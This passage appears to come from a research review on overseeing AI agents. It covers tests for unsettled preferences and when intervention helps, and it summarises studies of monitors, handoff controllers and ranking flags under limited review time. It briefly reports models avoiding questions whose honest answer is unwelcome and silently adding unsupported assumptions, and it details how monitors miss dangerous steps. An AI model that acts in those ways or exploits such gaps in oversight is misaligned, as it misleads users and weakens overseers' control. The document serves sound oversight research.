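| Picks one hypothesis at random and acts on it | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Has no settled weights, and tosses a coin unless one option is better under all the weights it allows | 100% | 100% | 50% |

An agent that picks a hypothesis at random assumes half the time that corridor A is clear, which makes A better by 10.5. The rest of the time it assumes that A is blocked, which makes B better by 9.5. An extra 0.5 changes neither choice. Similarly, if an agent allows any weight on speed from 0.2 to 0.8, A is still better under some weights and B under others.

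The first two rows show the test's biggest limitation. An agent that averages over its hypotheses responds to the sweetening exactly as it would in a harmless tie, even though it has a 50% chance of going down a blocked corridor. A response to sweetening therefore doesn't show that the wavering is harmless. A failure to respond is more informative, if the agent noticed the improvement and cares about it.

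To check this, the overseer can also offer A+ against the original A. A softmax agent that values A and B equally will take A+ equally often against either, 62% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 52.5% at a temperature of 5. An agent that acts on a random hypothesis always takes A+ over A, because A+ is better under both hypotheses, but takes it over B only half the time. So a difference between the two rates is a sign of unsettled preference at any temperature. Small shifts take many runs to detect. For an 80% chance of distinguishing 62% from 50%, the overseer needs about 260 runs with the sweetening and 260 without it.

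The test can also raise a false alarm if an agent ignores small differences. Suppose A is worth 5, B is worth 5.2, and the agent ignores any difference up to 0.4. It will prefer A+, worth 5.5, to A but not to B, so its preference will look unsettled even though A and B are nearly tied. A sweetening of more than twice the smallest difference the agent notices avoids this problem.

The overseer can also find out how unsettled the preference is by increasing the sweetening step by step until the agent always takes A. The agent that picks a hypothesis at random would need an improvement of more than 10. The agent with weights between 0.2 and 0.8 would need more than 6, because corridor A is 6 points behind at a weight of 0.2. If the weights ranged only from 0.49 to 0.51, anything above 0.2 would be enough.

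### Adding information and changing the weights

The sweetening test gives the same result for the confused agent in the third row of the table and the torn agent in the fourth. To tell them apart, the overseer can make two other changes, each starting again from the original options. One is to tell the agent where the obstacle is. The other is to tell it how much speed should count, for example 80%:

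| Case | After learning where the obstacle is | After setting the weight on speed to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Still split | Still split |
| Confusion | Takes the clear corridor | Still split |
| Conflict | Still split | Takes A, the fast corridor |

These changes also work for an agent that averages, which the sweetening test can't diagnose. But the overseer must already have some idea of which fact is missing or which objectives conflict. The sweetening test is most useful earlier, when the overseer has only an unexplained split and wants to know whether to look further.

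With a language model, the overseer can make all three changes by editing the prompt, but the edits may have side effects. If the overseer adds a bonus to one option, the model may take it as a hint about which option the user wants. The model could then switch because of the hint, even if its own comparison of the options is as unsettled as before. It helps to use an improvement that could plausibly be there by chance, such as a slightly earlier delivery time, and to add it to each option in turn.

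### Always answering "A"

A language model's bias toward one answer letter can also hide wavering. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or a car. They presented each pair in both orders and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. When a model had no strong preference, it often gave the same letter both times. GPT-4o favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B".

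An overseer could easily misread this, because the model looks decisive if the options always appear in the same order and evenly split if the order is random. The overseer can see that the model is choosing by letter rather than by outcome only by comparing the two orders.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret the habit of choosing the same letter in both orders as a way of expressing indifference when a prompt doesn't allow that answer. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It consistently took the money when they raised the sum to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Across many models, their estimates also predicted other choices much better when they treated a repeated letter as a 50/50 split.

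This is good evidence that the models don't really prefer whatever comes first. It is weaker evidence of indifference, because a confused or torn model could also split 50/50. The example resembles a sweetening test, but the changes of $2,000 and $7,000 are large, and a model with no settled way to compare $3,000 with a car could still prefer $10,000 to the car. An offer of $3,100 would be a better test, as long as the model reliably preferred $3,100 to $3,000 in both orders. Even then, a strong habit of answering "A" could hide a slight preference, so the overseer should check the probabilities of both letters if they are available.

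Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models chose more decisively, which they interpret as a sign that the models' preferences are becoming complete. But complete preferences can include ties, so a model that often splits evenly could still have complete preferences. Slightly improving one option in each evenly split pair would help show which pairs are ties.

### Allowing neutral answers

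A simpler approach is to let the model answer that it has no preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first in the abstract and then in concrete dilemmas. In some versions, the models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of picking a side.

In the abstract comparisons, neutral answers made up between 48% and 100% of the total, depending on the model. Leaving them out gave a ranking of values that usually matched the model's forced choices in the dilemmas much better. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests that forced choices in the abstract comparisons had mixed real priorities with arbitrary picks. Similarly, people in the St Andrews experiment chose more consistently when they could defer.

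Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well had the opposite effect. Some models then gave too few definite answers to rank, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. That drop doesn't mean the models' values had changed. An overseer also can't just count neutral answers, because they can have different causes. Qwen-3-8B answered "Depends" to most of the abstract questions, which could reflect real uncertainty or a habit of avoiding difficult questions.

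In principle, "Equal Preference" should indicate a tie, and "Depends" should indicate that a missing fact or weight would settle the choice. An overseer can test a reported tie by slightly improving either option and checking that the model then chooses it. If the model answers "Depends", the overseer can ask it to name a fact that would change its answer, then supply that fact and check that the answer changes.

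People's answers also depend on the form of the question. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* gives an example in which 48% of 104 people preferred a certain option when asked to choose directly. Only 12% of 170 did with a matching procedure, in which people typically adjust one option until it seems as good as the other. Matching is in effect a search for the sweetening that produces a tie, so an overseer who finds such a tie should confirm it with direct choices.

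### When the instructions leave the choice open

An agent may also fail to notice that a user's preferences don't settle a question. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models lists of preferences and asked questions about them. Some of the questions couldn't be answered from the lists, and the correct response was to say so. Accuracy was far lower on these than on questions with a definite answer, and in several settings it was close to zero.

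The models often added an assumption when the information they were given was not enough to answer the question. In one test, they compared two bundles of items given only a person's ranking of the individual items. If neither bundle was better item by item, the ranking didn't determine which one the person would prefer. In these cases, all four models nearly always chose the bundle with the top-ranked item, even when it contained only that item and the other contained 20. Their answers seldom included a note that this was an assumption.

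Adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped on some tasks. But in a test with incomplete rankings, it led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose that option when the question could be answered. GPT-5.2 had a similar fault even without the added option, and sometimes stopped searching before it found the chain of comparisons that gave the answer.

The questions were about someone else's preferences, so the results don't show what the models themselves prefer, but they do matter for agents that act on a user's behalf. An agent that silently adds a rule will choose the same bundle every time, and will respond to a sweetening only if the rule accounts for it. Its choices look settled although the user's preferences are not. The overseer would have to ask the user, or check whether the agent's reasoning contains an assumption that the instructions don't support.

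### Choices that the model has to carry out

In most of these tests, a model says what it would prefer, and its answer has no consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, instead made 20 models start work on whatever they chose. The models chose between questions to answer, between professional tasks, or between shorter and longer versions of the same task. The researchers cut off the professional tasks after 300 tokens, but the models didn't know this when they chose.

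The models had strong preferences. They favoured explaining concepts, avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, and generally ranked real-estate work near the bottom. The gap between the most and least popular types of question was typically large enough that a model would choose the favourite 97% of the time. An even split between two tasks is therefore not these models' default behaviour.

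The order of the options still mattered. Wang and colleagues estimated each model's bias towards one position and removed it from their preference scores. In the test with questions, six of the 20 models were so biased that they would pick one position at least 76% of the time when the options were equally attractive. More capable models were less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Leaving out the most biased models weakened this trend somewhat for questions, and for professional tasks the remaining 13 models showed no significant trend. Some of the apparent incoherence of less capable models may therefore come from a habit of choosing one position.

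The experiment on length suggests that shortening a task is a practical way to sweeten it. Models were more inclined to choose the shorter version when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. If a model splits its choices evenly between sorting words and converting temperatures, an overseer could shorten one of the lists slightly and see whether the split changes. Wang and colleagues didn't try this. They varied length only within a single type of task, and the longer version was always twice as long, which is too big a difference for a small-improvement test.

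## When does stepping in improve the outcome?

Stepping in improves the outcome only if the agent does better with help than it would have done alone. A high risk of failure doesn't guarantee this, because some agents would fail even with help and others would recover by themselves. Knowing why the agent wavers isn't enough either. An overseer who has diagnosed the hospital robot's confusion still can't help without knowing which corridor is blocked.

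Intervention value is the expected outcome if the overseer steps in, minus the expected outcome if the agent continues:

intervention value(s) = E[outcome if the overseer steps in at s] − E[outcome if the agent continues from s]

Both outcomes include downsides, such as delay or the time the overseer spends. The value of stepping in also depends on what the overseer does. Giving a hint, undoing the last action and handing the task to a more capable agent can have quite different values in the same state.

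### Two states with the same risk

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, contrast two states that have the same risk score, 0.82. In one, a stronger agent could still rescue the task. In the other, nobody could. The following numbers are a slightly softer version of their example. Success is worth 1, failure −1 and stopping the task 0, and a handoff to the stronger agent costs 0.05. The handoff succeeds 90% of the time in state A but only 18% of the time in state B, no more often than the original agent would:

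| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure if the agent continues | 82% | 82% |
| Value of continuing | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| Value of handing over | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| Value of stopping | 0 | 0 |
| Intervention value of the handoff | 1.39 | −0.05 |
| Best choice | Hand over | Stop |

An overseer who sees only the risk must treat both states alike. If the two are equally common, handing over every time is worth 0.03 on average, and stopping every time is worth 0. An overseer who could tell the states apart would average 0.375. This gain of 0.345 over always handing over has the same form as the value of information, with the two states in place of two hypotheses.

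A more accurate risk score may seem to be the answer. A score is calibrated if, for example, the agent fails 80% of the time in states with a score of 0.8. Recalibration usually passes every score through the same increasing function T, and then

T(score) > T(threshold) exactly when score > threshold

Recalibrating the scores leaves every state on the same side of the threshold, and two states with equal scores still have equal scores afterwards. If states A and B both score 0.82, and 0.82 turns out to mean a 70% risk, it means that for both of them. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this with Platt scaling, a standard method that fits an S-shaped curve. It cut the calibration error of an agent's stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but decisions based on that confidence got no better.

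Calibration does help an overseer who calculates the threshold from probabilities and payoffs. Suppose help always works and is worth 0.9, while success without help is worth 1 and failure is worth −0.5. If the agent would fail without help with probability p, letting it continue is worth 1 − 1.5p on average, so the overseer should step in when p exceeds 1/15, or about 7%. The overseer needs to know only this risk because stepping in has the same result in every state.

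### Replaying an agent to the same point

A normal log shows what happened after the action that the agent or overseer took, but not what would have happened otherwise. To get both, Zhang and colleagues used a form of rollout. Their agents were two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, working on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks. The procedure had five steps:

1. Record the agent's attempt at a task and choose some decision points in it.
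2. Restart the task and repeat the recorded actions up to one of those points, discarding the replay if any step differs from the original.
3. Run each alternative from there. The agent continues, an expert planner takes over, or the task stops.
4. Score each result as 1 for success or −1 for failure, minus 0.05 for a handoff and 0.01 per step. Stopping scores 0.
5. Train a controller, a program that chooses among the three alternatives, on these results.

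The trained controller uses only what has happened so far, including the step number, the kind of action the agent is taking and the agent's stated confidence. It doesn't run any alternatives before deciding.

The researchers measured regret, which is the score of the best alternative minus the score of the one the controller chose. They then kept the inputs and the learning method fixed and changed only what the controller learned to predict:

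| What the controller learned to predict | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.513 |
| The score if the agent continues | 0.451 |
| The handoff's score minus the score for continuing | 0.152 |
| Whether the handoff succeeds | 0.124 |
| The handoff's score | 0.094 |
| Both scores, compared directly | 0.069 |

The first five rows also use the same type of decision rule, so the drop from 0.513 to 0.094 comes from the training label alone. The 95% interval for the size of that drop is 0.340 to 0.501. A second set of tests, with decision points spread through each task, gave a similar result.

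The third row, the intervention value itself, isn't the best because the overseer can also stop the task. If handing off would score −0.7 and continuing would score −1.1, the intervention value is positive, but stopping is better than either. A controller that predicts both scores can compare all three options.

The risk score did badly because it grouped states like A and B together. Where it was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and stopping was best in 48%. The two kinds of case were mixed across the whole scale, so no threshold could have separated them.

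Luck could have affected these labels, since the researchers ran each alternative only once. So they returned to 72 points in ALFWorld and 72 in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, and tried both continuing and stepping in five times from each. The best option changed at only three points in ALFWorld and six in ScienceWorld, mostly where the two were nearly tied. These near-ties are between the overseer's options, not the agent's. On a doomed task, the agent's choice of action and the overseer's decision to step in may both make no difference. But a confused agent can face actions that differ greatly in value when the overseer has no way to help it choose between them.

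The planner also gave unusually good help. When the researchers stopped it after two or three steps, controllers that predicted a single fact about the handoff did worse on average than the one that predicted failure. Only the controller that compared both scores still did better than the failure predictor.

### A live test with a stronger model

A controller's choices affect which states come next, so a test on saved points might not carry over to real use. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran their controllers on 300 new household tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over after a handoff. The controllers chose again after every step:

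| Policy | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never step in | 0% | 24% | −0.719 |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% | −0.391 |
| Controller trained on failure | 48% | 37% | −0.146 |
| Controller trained on the results of each alternative | 35% | 45% | 0.020 |

The last controller handed over less often and completed more tasks. It even completed more than the policy of always handing over, perhaps because GPT-5.4 failed some tasks that the original agent would have completed.

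The average scores are less impressive. Since a failure subtracts as much as a success adds, stopping every task after one step would score −0.01, only 0.03 below the best controller. Zhang and colleagues also can't tell how much of the improvement came from better handoffs and how much from stopping at better moments.

### When the help is weak

The advantage nearly disappeared on two reasoning benchmarks, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. In both, stepping in meant asking the same model to work out its answer again. Compared with a failure-based rule, the fuller controller cut regret by 0.029 on GSM8K and 0.019 on HotpotQA, against 0.396 in ALFWorld. The HotpotQA reduction could easily be due to chance.

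To test whether weak help was the cause, the researchers recalculated the results as if the second answer were always right. The advantage rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K, but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on HotpotQA. Better help would therefore probably have made the controller more useful for mathematics, while on HotpotQA the risk score may already have contained most of the useful information. This evidence is only suggestive, because when help always works, the probability of failure is in principle enough to decide when to step in, and the remaining differences reflect how well each controller learned.

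The response to an alarm can matter more than the alarm itself. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used a small monitor to stop coding agents that seemed likely to fail. One agent solved 66.6% of its problems without the monitor. Restarting from scratch after an alarm raised this to 66.8%, whereas the researchers' own restart method raised it to 71.8%. They point out that a failing run may still contain useful edits, which a restart from scratch throws away.

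### Which step to correct

An overseer who expects a run to fail still has to decide when to step in. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested interventions at every step except the last in 1,864 runs by two language models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. They replayed each run up to the step being tested and tried four kinds of correction there: having the agent reflect on its progress, giving it a critique, having it execute an action chosen by a stronger model, or giving it advice based on mistakes it had made in other tasks. They then let the agent finish. This produced about 82,000 continuations, each with a measured change in the final score.

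They compared these changes with 14 measures of uncertainty, all calculated from the agent's token probabilities. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, the measures together were useful but far from perfect for predicting which runs would fail. Their scores reached 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen, where 0.5 is guessing.

The same measures were of very little use for choosing where to step in. For each failed run, the researchers ranked the steps by uncertainty and by how much the advice helped at each step. The rank correlation would be 1 if the two rankings were identical and 0 if they were unrelated. The best measure had a median correlation of only 0.15, and every measure had a negative correlation in at least a quarter of the runs.

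The best measure for choosing when to step in was poor at predicting failure. This measure is the probability the model gives to the answer "True" when asked whether its own step is correct. It was among the weakest predictors of failure for Gemma and slightly worse than chance for Qwen. An overseer who picked a measure because it predicted failure well could therefore have picked one that was bad for choosing when to step in.

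Finding the agent's mistake isn't enough to decide when to step in. In runs that the overseer could have rescued, the first error usually came in the last third, but the most helpful corrections came around the middle. Corrections helped less at steps a judge marked as wrong than at steps marked as right. The kind of correction matters too, since the best steps to correct matched only weakly across the four kinds.

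### A cap on harm to successful runs

Corrections can also make a successful run fail. On AppWorld, Li and colleagues found that correcting successful runs at a random step lowered their average score with all four methods, by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen. Each run scores either 0 or 1, so a drop of 0.32 means that about a third of Qwen's successful runs failed after correction. Correcting every run once, at a step chosen using the training data, lowered Qwen's overall success rate by 9.9 percentage points.

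Their controller, VoS (Value of Steering), limits how often this happens. It is trained on the measured results to predict the gain from a correction at each step, and it steps in only if the prediction reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the designers first choose α, the largest share of successful runs they are willing to disturb. They then take the highest predicted gain in each successful training run and set the threshold so that only a share α of those values lie above it. With 200 successful runs and an α of 10%, about 20 would cross the threshold.

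The cap limits the number of disturbed runs but not the damage to each one. If a third of disturbed successes become failures, a cap of 10% means losing about 3% of all successes. The cap is also not guaranteed to hold, because the researchers retrain the controller on all the training data after setting the threshold, which shifts its predictions a little, and because new tasks may differ from the old ones.

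VoS improved the results in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent and mode of use, by 7.8 points on average. In one mode, it monitors the agent live. In the other, it acts after the run ends and can rewind it to an earlier step, provided the agent's actions can be undone. Removing the cap, so that VoS corrected almost every run, reduced the gain in nine of the 12 combinations.

The training label also mattered here, though less than for Zhang and colleagues. With Gemma on AppWorld, the version that rewinds finished runs completed 73.4% of tasks when trained on measured gains and 69.3% when trained to predict failure, compared with 69.0% for Gemma without corrections. In live use, the two labels differed by only 1.1 points.

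### Recovery and disruption

An overseer may want to know whether a monitor is worth using at all before building such a large set of replays. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, propose a cheaper test that runs the same tasks with and without the monitor. Each task then falls into one of four groups. Their pilot in ALFWorld used 50 tasks, and its results correspond to roughly these numbers per 100:

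| | Succeeds with the monitor | Fails with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Fails alone (89) | 11 recovered | 78 |
| Succeeds alone (11) | 5 | 6 disrupted |

Let p be the share of tasks that fail without the monitor, r the share of those failures that it turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is positive when p × r is larger than (1 − p) × d, which rearranges to

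p > d / (r + d)

In the pilot, p was about 89%, r about 12% and d about 56%. The threshold is therefore 0.56/0.68, or 82%, and p is above that, so the monitor should help. It disrupted successes at more than four times the rate it recovered failures, but there were so few successes to disrupt that recoveries outnumbered disruptions.

Marketing researchers had the same problem long before language models. *Uplift* modelling predicts how much an advertisement changes a person's behaviour instead of how likely they are to buy. *Uplift Regression* (2019) describes "persuadables", who buy because of a campaign, and "do not disturb" customers, who are put off by it. *Boosting algorithms for uplift modeling* (2018) compares this to medicine, where some patients recover without treatment and others suffer more from the side effects than from the disease.

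The monitor was a small language model that predicted failure with a score of 0.94, where guessing would score 0.5. It could step in up to three times per task, either by undoing the last action and letting the agent try again or by adding a warning. In the full test of 202 ALFWorld tasks, the warning raised one agent's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. The prediction based on the pilot was right about the direction of the change but overestimated its size. With the pilot's rates and the full test's 94% failure rate, the formula gives a gain of about 8 points, compared with the actual 2.8. One reason may be that only five or six tasks in 50 succeed without help, which is far too few to measure the disruption rate well.

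On the other benchmarks, the accurate monitor mostly made results worse. With MiniMax-M2.1, even the least harmful version lowered scores by 25.5 points on HotpotQA and 30 points on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. In every HotpotQA run that the monitor turned from a success into a failure, the agent had already found the right answer within its first two steps. One agent correctly answered that a variety show was created in 1974, but after three interventions it searched at length and changed its answer to 2004. MiniMax-M2.1 gave no answer in 46% of runs with the monitor, compared with 3% without it. An overseer can therefore make an agent waver after it has settled on the right answer.

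Waiting a few steps before intervening reduced the harm on HotpotQA but removed the benefit on ALFWorld. Better prediction wouldn't have helped much either. Even if the monitor had intervened only on runs that were going to fail, it would have gained just 4 to 8 points on HotpotQA. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have gained 7 to 11 points, but that isn't an option when the first attempt takes an action that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

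The formula can't be wrong, because it only adds up recoveries and disruptions, but forecasts based on it can be. Vasudev and colleagues report that GLM-4.7 had a 25% recovery rate and a 15% disruption rate, pooled across HotpotQA and GAIA, which gives a threshold failure rate of 37%. GLM-4.7 failed 66% of the GAIA tasks, so the formula predicts a gain of about 11 points, yet every version of the monitor lowered its success rate there. The overseer has to measure the rates on the same kind of task, with the same agent and the same intervention.

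### Would the agent have recovered anyway?

An agent that succeeds after a correction might have succeeded on a second try without one. To control for this, Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, restart a failed run from an earlier step with the overseer's action in place of the agent's. As a placebo, they also restart it from the same step with the agent's own action, and they credit the correction only with the difference in success. When they restarted failed runs at random steps without changing anything, 28% of the continuations succeeded, and without a placebo these successes could all have been credited to the overseer.

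Li and colleagues ran a similar check by rewinding runs without adding a message. For Gemma on ALFWorld, correcting finished runs improved the success rate by 10.7 points, but only 5.0 points remained after subtracting the effect of rewinding. For Qwen in live use on AppWorld, no improvement remained. VoS was still the best method they compared in 10 of the 12 cases.

Canale and Soulis also found that one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was better at explaining failures than at preventing them. When it could see a whole failed run and replace one action, it raised the success rate by 45 points over the placebo. When it had to watch the same runs live, without knowing how they would end, the gain was 31 points. During live runs, it tended to step in early and tell the agent to read something, after which the agent could still make its original mistake. Three other models showed no clear difference between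 the two tasks.

Timing matters when an agent wavers because the agent may recover without help. *When to Intervene?* (2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that finds one product over budget and another that meets every requirement, then keeps switching between their pages without learning anything new. The agent already has the information it needs and may soon settle on the right product. If each switch carries a penalty of 0.01 and stepping in carries a penalty of 0.05, waiting is better as long as the agent settles in fewer than five switches.

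### Comparing the designs

The three main studies answer different questions, and the cheapest one tells the overseer the least about any single state:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Vasudev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they compare | Continuing, handing over and stopping, from the same point | A correction at every step, against the original run | Whole tasks with and without a monitor |
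| What the overseer learns | Which option is best in a given state | Whether to correct a run, and at which step | Whether to use the monitor at all |
| What the overseer needs | An environment that can replay exactly | The same, and far more runs | A pilot of about 50 tasks |

All three found that a good prediction of failure can lead to bad decisions about stepping in. They also agree that the result depends on the agent and the kind of help, so a rule that works for one agent may harm another.

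The three studies differ on how much intervening can help. Vasudev and colleagues think that intervening in the middle of a task can improve results only a little, but their monitor added no knowledge beyond a warning. All three studies used ALFWorld, where their best results were a gain of 2.8 points from the warning, 21 points from a controller that could hand over to GPT-5.4, and 26 points from advice based on past mistakes. The agents and task sets differed, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that Vasudev and colleagues found little room for improvement more because their monitor only gave a warning than because intervening can't help much.

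Exact replays also took Zhang and colleagues about twice as long as running the agent's continuation alone, although in a separate test a quarter of the extra runs kept 92% of the benefit. Exact replays may not be possible on a web page or in a customer's inbox, because the earlier state can't always be restored.

### Ties, confusion and conflict

None of these studies labels an agent's wavering as a tie, confusion or a conflict of objectives. They also chose states without checking whether the agent wavered in them. Any link between why an agent wavers and how much stepping in helps is therefore an inference.

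The corridor example suggests what to expect. Suppose the overseer can send the robot down either corridor at a cost of 0.5:

| Case | Robot alone | With the overseer | Intervention value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Confusion, overseer knows where the obstacle is | 5 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Confusion, overseer doesn't know either | 5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Conflict, overseer also gives speed and safety equal weight | 5 | 5 | −0.5 |
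| Conflict, overseer gives speed a weight of 0.8 | 5 | 8 | 2.5 |

Stepping in is never worth the interruption when the agent is wavering over a harmless tie. If the agent is confused or has conflicting objectives, the benefit depends on whether the overseer knows what the agent doesn't, either the missing fact or how to weigh the objectives correctly.

The closest evidence comes from *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They let agents spend extra computation comparing actions before choosing one, and measured how much this improved the outcome. The extra computation sometimes helped more when token entropy was high, and sometimes less. On a fact-checking task, the correlation between entropy and benefit was +0.43 for Llama-3.1 but −0.16 for Phi-3.5. A rule for when to use the extra computation can greatly reduce an agent's success rate if it gets this direction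 wrong. When the researchers deliberately reversed their own rule on HotpotQA, one agent's success rate fell from 95% to 58%.

They explain this with two kinds of state. In "decision-difficult" states, the agent has several workable options, and comparing them helps it find the best. In "intervention-unsuitable" states, it lacks evidence or has misread the situation, and further computation starts from the same gap or mistake. A test on HotpotQA gave mixed support. Adding the correct evidence to the prompt raised the correlation between entropy and benefit from −0.04 to +0.31, as expected. Restricting the evidence should have lowered it, but it rose to +0.12. They also define the two kinds of state by whether the benefit rises or falls with entropy, so they haven't identified the cause of uncertainty in any particular state.

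A state with missing evidence looks a lot like confusion, but help failed there because it was only more thinking by the same model, which can't supply a fact the model doesn't have. An overseer who could look up the fact might do the most good in those states.

In a direct test, the overseer would replay an agent several times from the same point to see whether it wavers, change the facts or the weights to find the cause, and then run each alternative to measure the intervention value. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) carried out the first step on a very small scale. It replayed three coding runs from ten decision points, four to six times each, and the agent's action varied at five of the ten points.

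## How should an overseer rank flags and limit false alarms?

An overseer with limited time should rank flags by how much a review is likely to help, rather than by how uncertain the agent seems. Dangerous steps are usually rare, so even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. People who see mostly false alarms tend to stop checking carefully, and then they miss the real ones.

### The arithmetic of rare events

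Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 steps a day, and 100 of those steps are dangerous. A detector flags 90% of the dangerous steps and 5% of the harmless ones, for a total of 5,085 flags. The overseer has time to review 200 of them and picks those at random.

The overseer could first drop the flags where the value gap is small. Assume that this filter removes 90% of the false alarms and loses 10% of the real ones:

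| | Real flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Dangerous steps found in 200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | about 4 |
| Detector and filter | 81 | about 500 | 14% | about 28 |

The calculation is easier to follow in odds:

odds that a flag is real = odds that a step is dangerous × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

The odds start at 1 to 999. The detector multiplies them by 0.9/0.05 = 18, and the filter multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9, which gives 162 to 999, or about 1 to 6. The second multiplication is valid only if the filter achieves those rates among states the detector has already flagged. If both rely on the same faulty value estimates, the filter will help less.

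When danger is rare, the overseer gains much more from removing false alarms than from catching the last few dangerous steps. Without the filter, even if a detector caught all 100 dangerous steps, the overseer would find only about 4 of them in 200 reviews. Cutting its false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would let the overseer find about 31.

A filter that used only the average value gap, though, would drop cases of confusion and conflict along with the harmless ties. The overseer should drop a flag only if the gap is small under every plausible hypothesis and for every objective, including any that the agent's own reward leaves out.

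Even with the filter, 72 of the 100 dangerous steps get through. The detector misses 10, the filter drops 9, and the other 53 are flagged, but nobody has time to review them.

### When is a review worth the time?

Let p be the probability that a flagged step is dangerous, and L the loss if the agent goes ahead with a dangerous step. Let r be the chance that a review prevents that loss, h the harm of interrupting a good run, and c the cost of the reviewer's time. Then

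value of a review = p × r × L − (1 − p) × h − c

The first two terms estimate the intervention value, and the last subtracts the cost of finding out whether to step in. The review is worth doing when the total is positive, which rearranges to

p > (h + c) / (rL + h)

Suppose the overseer measures everything in minutes of work. A review takes 3 minutes, interrupting a good run wastes 2, and a review prevents the loss 80% of the time. If a dangerous step would take 1,000 minutes to repair, the threshold is 5/802, or about 0.6%. The flags from the unfiltered detector are then worth reviewing on average, although 98% of them are false alarms. If the repair would take only 100 minutes, the threshold rises to about 6%, and only the filtered flags are worth reviewing. The acceptable false-alarm rate therefore depends on how much work a dangerous step would take to repair.

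The chance that a review works matters just as much. It is close to zero if the reviewer knows no more than the agent or sees the action only after it has happened.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, use almost the same formula to decide which comments OpenAI's automatic code reviewer should show programmers. They weigh the benefit of a correct comment against the effort of checking it and the harm from a false alarm. Even a correct comment can have negative value, for example if it points out a typo in somebody's private notebook.

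Trębacz and colleagues let the reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a noisy tool. Programmers changed their code in response to about 53% of the reviewer's comments. This is a rough measure of accuracy, since people can ignore a good comment or act on a bad one, but it is far above the 1.8% in the example. For the automatic checks they use in training, Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms to catch more bugs, because a false alarm there doesn't take up a person's time.

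### When reviews are capped

If more flags pass the threshold than the overseer can review, each review has a further cost, which is the other review that it displaces. The overseer should then rank flags by expected benefit per minute of review. In this example, the benefit is p × r × L − (1 − p) × h, with h again at 2 minutes:

| Flagged step | p | L (minutes) | r | Benefit (minutes) | Review time (minutes) | Benefit per minute |
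|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email a customer | 10% | 300 | 0.9 | 25 | 2 | 12.6 |
| Delete a database table | 5% | 2,000 | 0.9 | 88 | 10 | 8.8 |
| Send a colleague a rough draft | 50% | 20 | 0.9 | 8 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Continue a run that is almost beyond help | 90% | 500 | 0.02 | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |

An overseer with no limit on review time would review all four flags, because each benefit is larger than the review time. An overseer with only 12 minutes should review the email and the database deletion, for a benefit of 113 minutes. Ranking by the probability of danger nearly reverses the order. The overseer would then spend nine minutes on the other two flags and the email, for a benefit of 42 minutes, and have too little time left to review the deletion.

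Flags arrive throughout the day, and the overseer can't wait until evening to rank them. A practical solution is to find the benefit per minute that would have selected about 200 flags on past days and use that as the next day's threshold. The overseer should also count the flags that were worth reviewing but fell below this threshold. If that number grows, the company needs more reviewers or fewer agents.

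### Robots that ask when several options remain

An agent can also raise its own flags by asking for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. The model lists four possible next actions, KnowNo adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns each of the five a probability. KnowNo then discards the implausible options. If one remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

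The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique with a guaranteed error rate. The designers collect example situations (Ren and colleagues used 400), label the correct action in each, and record the probability that the model gave it. Suppose they want the robot to keep the correct action among its options in 85% of situations, and the model gave that action a probability of at least 0.2 in 85% of the examples. The cut-off is then 0.2, with a small correction for the number of examples, and the robot keeps every option at or above it. If two options had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.35, the robot would keep both and ask for help.

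The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because poor probabilities only lead to more questions for the person. But it requires that new situations resemble the examples and that the person answers correctly.

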